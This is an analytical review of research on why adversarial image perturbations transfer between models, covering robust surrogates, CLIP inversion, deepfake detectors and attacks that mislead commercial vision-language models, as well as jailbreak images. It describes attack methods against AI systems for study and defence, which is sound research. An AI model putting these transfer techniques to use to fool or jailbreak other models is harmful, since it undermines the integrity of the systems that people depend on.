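Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer with non-robust features. They think these features are properties of the data, so two networks trained on separate samples of the same data are likely to learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature in the surrogate also reverses it in the victim, whether or not a person can see the feature. They claim only that transfer can arise this way.

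The rival explanation, semantic transfer, is that perturbations transfer because they contain features of the target concept that many models detect. If a perturbation adds a beak and feathers to a photograph, any reasonably good classifier should give "bird" a higher score, whatever its architecture or training.

Both accounts attribute transfer to features that models share, so both can fit most cases in which a perturbation made for one model also fools a similar model. But their simplest forms make different predictions about robust and standard models.

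| Surrogate and victim | If shared non-robust features cause transfer | If shared visible features cause transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard to standard | Strong | Weak |
| Very robust to standard | Weak | Strong |
| Standard to robust | Weak | Weak |
| Robust to robust | Weak | Strong |

The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues support non-robust features as the explanation for transfer when the victim is a standard network. Perturbations from another standard network fooled it almost every time, while those from a robust network fooled it far less often. But Mądry and colleagues attacked with the same budget they had used for training, which left little room for perturbations from the robust network to add features of another class. Later studies used attack budgets that were much larger relative to the training budget, and got quite different results.

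### Learning from perturbations and being fooled by them

Ilyas and colleagues tested their account on five network architectures. They trained a network of each architecture on their images with shifted labels, which contained perturbations made on a standard ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of each architecture. The adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the perturbations. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they also ran the comparison with targeted attacks.

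The visible objects in that training set don't match their labels, so the result links transfer to patterns that people don't see. Nakkiran's own perturbations are consistent with this, since they didn't transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them.

Still, this is a correlation across five architectures and one surrogate, and it could have several explanations. An architecture that processes images much as a ResNet-50 does might both learn easily from the ResNet-50's perturbations and be easily fooled by them. Stevinson and colleagues' proposal that networks store ordinary features with similar overlaps would predict the same correlation. The test is stronger evidence against visible features as the cause of this transfer than for any particular account of the invisible features.

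### Textures that belong to visible objects

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed a middle position, that some non-robust features are parts of things people see. For example, a network might recognise dogs partly by the texture of the nose, which looks meaningless on its own and which a small perturbation can change. Springer and colleagues call such features "entangled" with robust ones and contrast them with dataset artefacts that have no connection to the visible object.

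To look for entangled features, they trained networks on perturbed images with reassigned labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that only non-robust features would help with real photographs. They then tested these networks on images built to preserve only what a robust network represents. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, accuracy should have been no better than chance. Accuracy was 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%.

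The CIFAR-10 result is barely above chance, but the test is hard because these networks have also learned to link each visible object with a wrong label. A bigger problem is that the test images may themselves contain faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had found that networks trained on images of this kind are only partly robust, which would be surprising if the images contained only robust features. So the experiment makes entanglement plausible but doesn't establish it.

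Springer and colleagues also measured how much a standard network shares with networks of varying robustness. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images so that each preserved what a particular network represents, then had a separate standard ResNet-50 classify them.

| Training budget (ℓ2) of the network used to rebuild the images | Accuracy of a separate standard network (%) |
|---|---|
| None (standard) | 58.3 |
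| 1/16 | 79.9 |
| 1/4 | 75.1 |
| 1/2 | 69.2 |
| 1 | 56.3 |

The standard network could make more use of a slightly robust network's representations than of another standard network's. This suggested that slightly robust networks would also be good surrogates, and on CIFAR-10 they were. With an attack budget of 2, targeted perturbations from a standard surrogate mostly failed on other architectures. Perturbations from surrogates trained with a budget of about 1/16 succeeded far more often, but success fell as the training budget grew beyond that.

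### Slightly robust surrogates on ImageNet

Four months later, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran a larger test in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and gave each a different target class. For every photograph, they computed a targeted perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 on ResNet-50 surrogates of varying robustness. The next table shows the percentage of images that each victim model, none of which had adversarial training, assigned to the target class.

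| Victim | Standard surrogate | Surrogate trained at 0.1 | Surrogate trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| Vision transformer | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Random guessing would produce the target class about 0.1% of the time, so these rates are strong evidence of shared features. The large gains on the vision transformer and CLIP are especially striking because neither shares the surrogate's architecture, and CLIP was trained on captions rather than ImageNet labels.

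The best surrogate depends on the victim. For convolutional victims, transfer success peaked when the surrogate's adversarial training budget was about 0.1 and kept falling above 1. For victims adversarially trained with a budget of 3, standard surrogates were useless, and success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

The best surrogate also depends on what the attack maximises. The table shows attacks that raise the target's raw score. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the surrogate trained at 1 did better than the one trained at 0.1 on eight of the ten victims. The advantage of some robustness over none is solid, but 0.1 isn't always the best value.

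### Why a middling level works best

Training with an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 allows perturbations that, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, change each pixel value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The perturbations used in the attack can have an ℓ2 length of about 24, more than 200 times the training limit. Many patterns could therefore withstand the perturbations used in training but not those used in the attack.

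This suggests an explanation close to the one Springer and colleagues give. A standard network relies partly on patterns so fragile that a perturbation of length 0.1 can reverse them, and many of these may be peculiar to that network. Light adversarial training reduces the network's reliance on them, so an attack on the lightly trained network must change sturdier patterns, many of which other standard networks also use. Heavy adversarial training stops the network from using many of these sturdier patterns too. An attack on a heavily trained network leaves them unchanged, so a standard victim that relies on them keeps its original classification.

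Springer and colleagues checked this by using the surrogate to perturb 990 photographs towards the representation of each of ten others, then measuring the cosine similarity of the representations in the victim.

| Victim | Standard surrogate | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
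| Vision transformer | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The values are comparable only within a row. CLIP has a similarity of 0.53 even with the standard surrogate, whose targeted attacks on CLIP almost always fail, so it probably represents unrelated photographs quite similarly. Within each row, similarity rises and then falls, roughly as the success of the targeted attacks does. Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network shares many features with every standard network they tested, while standard networks share surprisingly few with each other.

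Similarity might also fall at the right of the table because a very robust surrogate is harder to manipulate, so a fixed budget may not bring the two representations close together even in the surrogate itself. This probably contributes to the decline in targeted transfer, but weak perturbations can't be the whole reason, because the same highly robust surrogates gave the best results against robust victims.

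Neither account in its simple form predicts a peak in the middle. If transfer depended on fragile, invisible patterns, even light adversarial training should have reduced it. If it depended on visible parts of the target, it should have been highest for the surrogates whose perturbations people recognise most easily, but it wasn't. Gaziv and colleagues used perturbations about as long as the largest that Springer and colleagues allowed, and found that those from a ResNet-50 trained at 3 changed people's answers more than those from one trained at 1. Between those two values, transfer to standard convolutional networks was falling. So more visible perturbations seem to have transferred less well, although nobody measured both effects on the same pictures.

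Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget. A pattern that survives a perturbation of length 0.1 but not one of length 24 is robust during training and non-robust during the attack, so supporters of either account could say it fits theirs. The entangled features that Springer and colleagues proposed, such as the texture of a nose, would fit this middle range well. Their experiments measured transfer and did not test whether a person would recognise the target in perturbations made of such textures.

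### Robust networks as attackers

Awad and colleagues defend semantic transfer more directly. They adversarially trained networks of 36 architectures with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and compared them with standard versions. For the main transfer experiment, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, with a standard and a robust version of each. They perturbed 2,000 ImageNet photographs with untargeted attacks at 16/255 and measured how many the victims still classified correctly.

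Robust victims are less accurate even before the attack, so the victims' accuracy after the attack is a misleading measure of transfer by itself. The next table adds their average accuracy on the clean photographs, calculated from the results for individual networks, and the resulting loss in accuracy. The loss is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Surrogate and victim | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
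|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to robust | 64.3 | 13.16 | 51.2 | 80 |
| Robust to standard | 78.3 | 26.58 | 51.7 | 66 |
| Standard to standard | 78.3 | 32.88 | 45.4 | 58 |
| Standard to robust | 64.3 | 48.09 | 16.2 | 25 |

Awad and colleagues highlight the 13.16% figure and argue that adversarial training gives networks a shared weakness. The figure is low partly because robust victims have lower clean accuracy to begin with. Perturbations from robust surrogates lowered accuracy by almost the same number of percentage points in standard and robust victims, though robust victims lost a larger share of their clean accuracy. Perturbations from standard surrogates clearly transferred poorly to robust victims on either measure.

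The attack budget is eight times the training budget, and the robust models had no real protection against perturbations of that size. PGD computed directly on the robust DenseNet-201 had already cut its accuracy from 64.9% to 9.7% at 5/255. The result therefore doesn't show that robust networks are easy to fool within their training budget.

Awad and colleagues' attack was untargeted, and an untargeted attack can also succeed without adding features of any particular concept. If a perturbation blurs the outline of a dog and breaks up its face, many networks might misclassify the image, but each in a different way because the perturbation added no features of another animal. Perturbations from a robust network may be especially good at this because they act on the visible parts of the object. Visible features would then be important for transfer, but this would not support the semantic transfer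 claim that the perturbation adds features of the target concept.

Their results for individual pairs show that similarity between the models also matters. When the victim had standard training and was a larger version of the surrogate's architecture, the standard surrogate was usually better.

| Surrogate and standard victim | Victim accuracy, standard surrogate (%) | Victim accuracy, robust surrogate (%) |
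|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 14.4 | 22.9 |
| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 33.9 | 39.5 |
| MobileNetV2 to MobileNetV3 | 21.3 | 11.1 |

The exception is MobileNet, whose third version borrows from the EfficientNet design, according to Awad and colleagues. Architecture also mattered when both networks were robust. Perturbations from robust convolutional surrogates left robust convolutional victims with an average accuracy of 9%, while those from the robust vision transformer left them with 24%. This gap is hard to explain if the perturbations worked only through visible features that every good classifier recognises, although part of it may come from a smaller, weaker transformer having learned poorer visible features.

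The evidence for visible features comes from attribution maps. Awad and colleagues made theirs with integrated gradients, which adds up a network's gradients over a series of images brightening from black to the photograph. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121's map highlighted the head, body and legs, while the standard version's highlighted feather textures and patches of background. The researchers infer that attacks on robust networks disrupt general visual concepts, which other networks share.

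This hypothesis is reasonable, but a few maps aren't enough evidence for it. They show which parts of a photograph influence the network, not what a perturbation changed. Awad and colleagues also use similar maps to explain why some standard networks transfer well to related ones. Measuring how closely each surrogate's map resembled each victim's, and comparing that with transfer across all the pairs, could have shown the explanation to be wrong.

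### Shared sensitivity

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a measure in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They argue that tests with untargeted attacks at 16/255 overstate genuine transfer, because perturbations of that size can degrade an image enough to lower many models' accuracy. At that budget, ordinary PGD on a standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard classifiers in only 6.2% of cases, while PGD on a robust Swin-B, a vision transformer, fooled four standard classifiers in 78.5%. The two surrogates differ in architecture as well as training. For their main experiments, they lowered the budget to 4/255 and used only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack, which removes differences in clean accuracy.

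They compared four standard ImageNet classifiers with four robust ones. For each photograph and classifier, they turned the input gradient into a map with one entry per pixel value. An entry is +1 if raising that value raises the loss, −1 if it lowers the loss, and 0 if the effect is below a threshold. They then averaged the cosine similarity of two classifiers' maps over 100 photographs. For example, the maps (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, 0) have a similarity of 2/√6 ≈ 0.82. Two classifiers that respond to the same parts of a photograph but in unrelated directions would score about zero, since agreements and disagreements in sign would cancel.

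The similarity between two classifiers' maps was near zero when at least one of them was standard. It was consistently positive when both were robust, even if their architectures differed. The robust classifiers' maps also concentrated on the objects in the photographs, while the standard classifiers' maps looked like noise.

Transfer followed a similar pattern but was weak everywhere. PGD perturbations made on one robust classifier fooled another in 1.4% to 13.6% of cases, 5.8% on average. Robust classifiers are hard to fool at 4/255 with any attack, so Wang and colleagues divided each rate by the success rate of an attack made directly on the victim. The result for transfer from the robust Swin-B to the robust ViT-B, for example, is 13.6/42.0, or 32%.

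Two versions of ResNet-50, one standard and one robust, show how much it matters whether transfer rates are divided by the success rate of direct attacks on the target. Perturbations made on the standard version fooled the robust one in 0.4% of cases, or about 1% after the division, despite the shared architecture. Perturbations made on the robust version fooled the standard one in 5.6% of cases, nearly the same as the raw average between robust classifiers. The division raises that average but leaves the 5.6% unchanged, because direct attacks always fool the standard ResNet-50. The lack of transfer from standard to robust classifiers is clear in the raw rates, but the claim that robust classifiers fool each other more than they fool standard ones depends largely on the division.

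A comparison of attacks provides a better argument for shared sensitivity. Against standard classifiers, the best attack designed for transfer succeeded in 14.3% of cases, compared with 2.8% for PGD. Between robust classifiers, the same attack succeeded in 5.9% of cases and PGD in 5.8%. Although PGD is not designed for transfer, running it on a robust surrogate apparently finds directions that also matter to other robust networks.

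Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step of PGD follows the signs of the gradient, so two classifiers with similar maps will produce similar perturbations. Saying that the maps are highly similar is therefore almost the same as saying that small perturbations transfer, and why the maps are similar remains unexplained. The maps are also based on the loss for the correct class, so they contain no particular target concept.

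In high dimensions, perturbations can also transfer well even when similarity is near zero. In a linear classifier with 150,528 weights of equal size, suppose the signs of a perturbation have a correlation of only 0.05 with the signs of the best possible one. The perturbation would still shift the score 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19 times as much as random noise of the same size. Perturbations made for one standard network could therefore fool another even if the two networks' maps look unrelated.

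Wang and colleagues found much stronger transfer between purifiers, defences that clean an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Perturbations made using one diffusion-based purifier fooled systems using eight other purifiers 58.0% to 96.2% of the time. All of these systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier, which must account for some of the transfer, but not all of it. Against DiffPure, one of the stronger purifiers, perturbations made using the diffusion-based purifier succeeded on 63.6% of images, while those made using a simple averaging filter succeeded on only 7.4%.

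### Deepfake detectors

If models can share weaknesses for reasons unrelated to visible features, transfer should depend on how similar their training histories are, even without robust training. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tests this with 60 deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated. The researchers trained one detector for each combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining (classifying ImageNet photographs or recognising faces) and five sets of manipulated images.

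For each of 60 detectors, they perturbed 2,000 manipulated images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so that the detector would classify them as authentic, and then tested the perturbed images on the other 59. They used AutoAttack and a second attack whose perturbations must still work when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, resized or made noisy. On average, perturbations made on one detector succeeded on another in 7.2% of cases with AutoAttack and 19.5% with the second attack.

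To isolate the effect of each property, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that didn't, matching the pairs on the other properties. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
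| Same architecture family, different backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The large effect of pretraining suggests that detectors keep many of the sensitivities they acquired then, even after training on a new task. The order of importance also changed with the attack, so transfer depends on more than one kind of similarity between models. Mamede and colleagues speculate that a shared backbone gives detectors similar decision boundaries near an image, and that shared data leads them to learn similar features. They note that they did not measure gradients or representations.

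However, transfer didn't require a close match. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as vulnerable if any perturbation from an allowed group of surrogates fooled the victim. When they excluded surrogates that shared the victim's backbone or its full set of manipulated training images, an average of 64.5% of images were still vulnerable. The remaining surrogates could share the victim's pretraining, though, and an attacker could reach this rate only by knowing which perturbation would work on each image.

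The study provides little direct evidence about semantic transfer, because "authentic" has no characteristic parts like a beak or a wheel. Mamede and colleagues did not test whether successful perturbations hid visible traces of manipulation or exploited something no person would notice. They also trained each kind of detector only once and included none with adversarial training. But their results show that backbone and training history can change transfer by 20 points or more with the attack held fixed, and the surrogates in the other studies also differ in these ways.

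### Visible content and model similarity

None of these experiments varied visible content while holding model similarity fixed. Springer and colleagues, Awad and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all varied the surrogate's robustness. That changes how its perturbations look, but it also changes which invisible patterns the surrogate still uses and how closely its gradients match the victim's. Any of these could explain the resulting transfer. Ilyas and colleagues instead tested perturbations from one surrogate on different victims, and transfer still changed.

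A direct test would use one slightly robust network as the surrogate and the same victims throughout. Researchers could make many targeted perturbations of equal size on the surrogate, keep those that fool it with similar confidence, and ask people how easily they recognise the target in each. If semantic transfer is right, the more recognisable perturbations should lead victims to the target more often, even among perturbations of the same photograph towards the same class. If recognisability makes no difference once the surrogate's confidence is equal, the visible features are probably a by-product of whatever the models share. The test would be imperfect, because a perturbation with a clearer beak may also contain more of the faint patterns that go with beaks.

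## Whether visible features explain transfer to vision-language models, 2021 to 2026

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words and has no fixed list of classes, so a perturbation can target any object, person or phrase. In 2026, researchers found that perturbations made on public versions of CLIP led several commercial vision-language models to perceive a chosen target. They suggested that this works because the perturbations carry the target's visible features. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, learned from captions, and this affects what can count as a visible feature.

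### Pictures and words in one space

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder $\phi$ turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder $\psi$ turns a caption into a list of the same length. The similarity between a picture $x$ and a caption $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$s(x,t) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \psi(t)\big).$$

CLIP trains on captioned pictures from the internet. Each training step raises the similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers the picture's similarity to the other captions in the batch. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption most similar to the picture. For example, with two-dimensional embeddings, a picture at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to a caption at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 to a caption at (1, 0), so the first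 caption would be the prediction.

A targeted perturbation has to move the image's embedding towards the target's. In CLIP, features that look very different can do this. A photograph of someone in a Spider-Man costume, a comic-book drawing and a poster with the name on it may all have captions that mention Spider-Man, so the image encoder learns to place all three near the same words.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found single units in CLIP that respond to the same concept in different forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". By comparison, a person-detecting unit in Inception, an older image classifier, responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, they judged that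 76% had one understandable theme and 18% had several.

CLIP's response to writing can override its response to the object in the picture. In one example, a photograph of a meerkat has the word "iPod" written over it eight times, and CLIP gives "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same work, describes a unit that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and reports that activating it can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

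A person can also read "iPod" in the image, but still sees a meerkat. So some of the visible features that move CLIP's embedding are ones a person would recognise without being misled. Given CLIP's training, one would expect a search for a picture that matches a phrase to produce bits of the phrase in writing.

### Recovering pictures from ordinary and robust CLIP

One way to see what CLIP associates with a phrase is to start from noise and search for a picture whose embedding matches it. This is called inversion. It resembles a targeted attack, except that there is no photograph to stay close to. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, maximised

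$$\cos\big(\phi(A(x)),\, \psi(t)\big) + \mathrm{Reg}(x).$$

$A$ is a random change to the picture, such as a small shift, a colour change or added noise, and the search works on many changed copies at once. The second term favours smooth pictures. With an ordinary CLIP model, the search produced recognisable scenes for prompts as unusual as a panda mixing chemicals, and recognisable faces for the names of well-known actors.

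These images also transferred to another model. When Kazemi and colleagues made images for prompts about a male or a female student, a second CLIP model assigned them the gender in the prompt more than 99% of the time. This is a form of targeted transfer without a small perturbation budget, but both models were versions of CLIP, so they may have had much more in common than their response to the visible content.

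A picture that matches a phrase may also show things the phrase doesn't mean. For "a beautiful landscape", the words closest to the prompt's embedding were ones like "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to the finished picture's embedding included many insults. An automated checker also flagged the picture as sexual in three separate attempts.

Jalwana and colleagues had already drawn recognisable patterns from a standard classifier, so it isn't surprising that ordinary CLIP contains them too. They may even be easy to draw from CLIP, since *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) reports that CLIP is much easier to invert than a classification network at the same depth, perhaps because CLIP keeps more of the original image for use in a wide range of tasks. That work relied on a diffusion model for information about what natural images look like, so some of what is visible in its reconstructions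 comes from that model.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, did the comparison that separates the model from these aids. They took ordinary CLIP models and adversarially trained the image encoders on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. One version of the training needs no labels. It minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2,$$

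where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the encoder before this training. The new encoder thus learns to give an attacked picture the embedding that the old one gave the clean picture, and remains compatible with CLIP's text encoder. The other version trains the encoder to match attacked pictures with captions that name their ImageNet classes.

They then ran a search from a noisy grey picture, without random changes or a preference for smoothness. Against ordinary CLIP, the search produced mostly noise, whether the target was a photograph's embedding or a phrase. Against robust CLIP, it recovered the subject, colours and layout of the target photograph, and sometimes small details such as text, although the embedding has only 640 numbers. When the target was a phrase, the search against robust CLIP produced clearly recognisable features of paintings, public figures and complex scenes, but the pictures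 were less realistic than those recovered from photographs.

When Croce and colleagues added random changes to the search, ordinary CLIP could also produce meaningful pictures, which agrees with Kazemi and colleagues' results. The pictures from robust CLIP were still clearly better. As with classifiers, the ordinary model has learned recognisable features, but its gradient leads to them only with help that the robust model does not need.

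Robust CLIP also matched human judgments of image similarity more closely. In NIGHTS, a standard test, people judged which of two images looked more like a third. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of three versions of a CLIP model chose the same image as people did, before and after an attack on the third image.

| Image encoder | Unaltered images | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
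| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP, trained without labels | 90.6 | 74.3 |
| Robust CLIP, trained with class names | 92.3 | 81.9 |

Robust training usually lowers accuracy, and it did lower these encoders' accuracy at classifying ordinary images, but it raised their accuracy on this test. Croce and colleagues suggest that robust training suppresses meaningless features and leaves those related to higher-level concepts. The result supports the idea that robust CLIP's measure of similarity is closer to people's judgments, although a choice between two pictures doesn't show which features the model or a person used to make it.

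Large changes made against robust CLIP are much more recognisable than those made against ordinary CLIP. The inversions don't show what a small perturbation of a photograph looks like, because the search could change the whole picture.

### The claim that transfer works through concepts

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on several public CLIP models and tried them on commercial vision-language models whose architecture and weights they didn't know, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Many of the perturbations still led these models to describe the target instead of what the photograph showed.

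They suggest why in an appendix on transfer. They started from random noise and optimised a picture to match the embedding of the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette and legible fragments of the words "Elon", "is" and "smoke". When they gave this picture to Grok 4.2 and asked for a new image based on it, Grok produced a photorealistic picture of Musk smoking.

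Zhang and colleagues note the resemblance to earlier findings on robust models. They infer that their perturbations transfer because they work at the level of concepts, not by exploiting one model's decision boundaries. They expect such perturbations to work on any model that represents images similarly enough to CLIP. When discussing limitations, they more cautiously observe that perturbations against CLIP tend to contain "some perceptual features" even at 4/255 or 8/255, that people may notice these features in high-resolution pictures, and that the features may partly explain why the perturbations transfer so well.

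In tests that tried to make the models mistake one public figure for another, targeted success rose sharply with the perturbation budget. It was close to zero for every model at 4/255, higher at 8/255 (the budget for the main experiments), and substantially higher again at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues think that strong transfer between models may inherently require larger patterns. In at least one exception, a 4/255 perturbation of a smartwatch picture towards a toy watch changed most models' answers. The two objects look much alike, so the perturbation may have had less to change.

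Semantic transfer would predict a threshold of this kind, because a larger budget leaves more room for visible parts of the target. On a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation that uses its full budget at every pixel has an ℓ2 length of about 6 at 4/255, 12 at 8/255 and 24 at 16/255. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people began to name the target at a length of about 9, which lies between the values for 4/255 and 8/255. But that estimate was for perturbations from a robust network, and even much larger ones from a standard network had no such effect.

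The threshold also fits other explanations. A larger perturbation moves the embedding further, whatever it consists of, and a perturbation that only partly matches the victim's sensitivities must be larger to have the same effect. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that transfer rose steeply with size for perturbations that looked like noise. Distinguishing these explanations would require varying how recognisable the target is while keeping the perturbation budget fixed.

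### What one picture can show

The search that produced the picture of Musk did not have to stay close to a photograph, so it could create a figure from scratch. A perturbation of at most 8/255 has to leave the original photograph visible, so the features that appear in an unconstrained search may contribute little to it. Engstrom and colleagues did find some visible features at small perturbation budgets, but on a robust network.

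The comparison with robust models is also less direct than it appears. Zhang and colleagues used publicly available CLIP models, which normally have no adversarial training, and Croce and colleagues got mostly noise from a plain search on such a model. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues optimised against several models at once, which may cancel patterns peculiar to one model and reinforce those that all the models associate with the phrase. Averaging over photographs may have had a similar effect when Jalwana and colleagues got their pictures from a standard classifier. If this explanation is right, the visible figure reflects what the surrogate models have in common and doesn't show that any of them is robust.

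The written fragments are another problem for the inference. Grok could have read "Elon" and "smoke" and drawn a picture to match, as a person might on finding those words in a blurry image, or it could have recognised the figure. The puzzle is why a model would perceive Musk in a photograph in which people still clearly see someone else, and responding to legible words or a visible likeness isn't that kind of mistake.

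A single example also can't show how common visible content is among these perturbations, or whether perturbations with more of it transfer better. A picture with no recognisable figure might have transferred just as well.

People are a useful comparison because they recognise visible concepts well and share no training with CLIP beyond what they see in the world. The perturbations were meant to change the model's interpretation of a photograph but not people's. If they work through visible features, the attacked models must be far more sensitive than people to faint versions of those features. This is possible, since Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations of 2/255 slightly affected people's choices and usually fooled another network. But "visible" then means only that a person could find the feature on close inspection, and a model that responds to it so strongly isn't using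 it as people do.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, models could detect a perturbation as noise and still perceive the wrong person. The researchers showed Claude, Grok and ChatGPT a picture of a woman next to a version perturbed towards a picture of a man, and asked whether both showed the same person. All three said no. When asked which picture someone had manipulated, they correctly chose the perturbed one because of its visible noise and artefacts.

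Image-editing systems given perturbed pictures still reproduced the original subject, and models often read the original text even when the perturbation had changed what else they perceived. These results suggest that the perturbations don't replace one concept with another in a way that every model recognises, but strongly affect some ways of processing an image and barely affect others.

The perturbations could transfer because the models are similar, even without any visible features. Many vision-language models use CLIP or an encoder trained on images and captions in much the same way. The commercial models' encoders are not public, but if they were trained similarly, they may respond to many of the same faint patterns. Mamede and colleagues found that shared pretraining alone made perturbations transfer better between deepfake detectors, even with no obvious visible target.

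Zhang and colleagues' prediction about models with representations similar to CLIP's doesn't help to decide between the two explanations, because both imply it. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the transfer of such perturbations to low-level perceptual representations that different architectures share. Low-level patterns and concepts could both be involved, since a concept such as a face depends on edges and textures. But perturbations that act on shared textures wouldn't need to contain anything a person would recognise as the target.

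### Images that did not transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that jailbreak images, which are meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, rarely transfer between models. This suggests that similar encoders alone do not make every kind of attack transfer easily. They tested more than 40 open models and used another language model to rate how harmful and helpful the answers were.

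Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder such as CLIP processes the picture, a small connector network translates the encoder's output, and a language model uses the translation together with the user's text. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images against 30 of these models, one at a time. Each image worked only on the model it was made for, even when other models shared its image encoder or language model. Optimising against eight models at once had helped in earlier work on classifiers, but here the resulting images worked only on those eight.

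Some transfer appeared when the models were nearly identical. When two models started from the same weights and one had extra training data, an image made for one raised the other's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes, which scored about 40% with the image and 30% without. Attacking eight models very similar to the victim produced strong transfer, except when the victim's connector had gone through a separate first stage of training. Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out transferable jailbreak images.

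These failures are consistent with semantic transfer, because "comply with this request" has no beak, face or other visible part for a jailbreak image to show. But they do rule out the simplest explanation based on similarity. Training usually changes the connector and the language model but not the encoder, so two models with the same encoder would get exactly the same encoder output from an image. Since the jailbreak works on only one of them, it must exploit something that comes after the encoder.

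### Data space and representation space

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks in data space, which change a model's input, from attacks in representation space, which change the values inside it. They hypothesize that data-space attacks can transfer between models, while representation-space attacks usually fail to transfer unless the models arrange their internal values in similar ways.

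They prove this for a simple case. One network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation and $w$ a list of weights. A second network computes the same function but stores its representation differently:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w.$$

Because $Q$ is invertible, as a rotation is, the two changes cancel in $\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x)$. Both networks therefore give the same output for every input, including perturbed ones. But adding the same perturbation $\delta$ to each network's representation shifts the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$, which can be quite different.

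Suppose the first network has two internal values and uses only the first value, so $w = (1, 0)$. The best attack on its representation raises that value. If the second network has the same representation turned by 90 degrees, it uses only its second value, and the same attack does nothing. With a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the effect on the second network is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{H}$ of the effect on the first network. For 640 dimensions, that is about 4%.

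Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations added to the images worked almost as well on other networks as on the ones they were made for. Perturbations added to a layer inside the network mostly failed on other networks, although those added to the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there. The image perturbations were also very large. Their smallest ℓ∞ budget was 0.25, about 64 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which left plenty of room for visible features.

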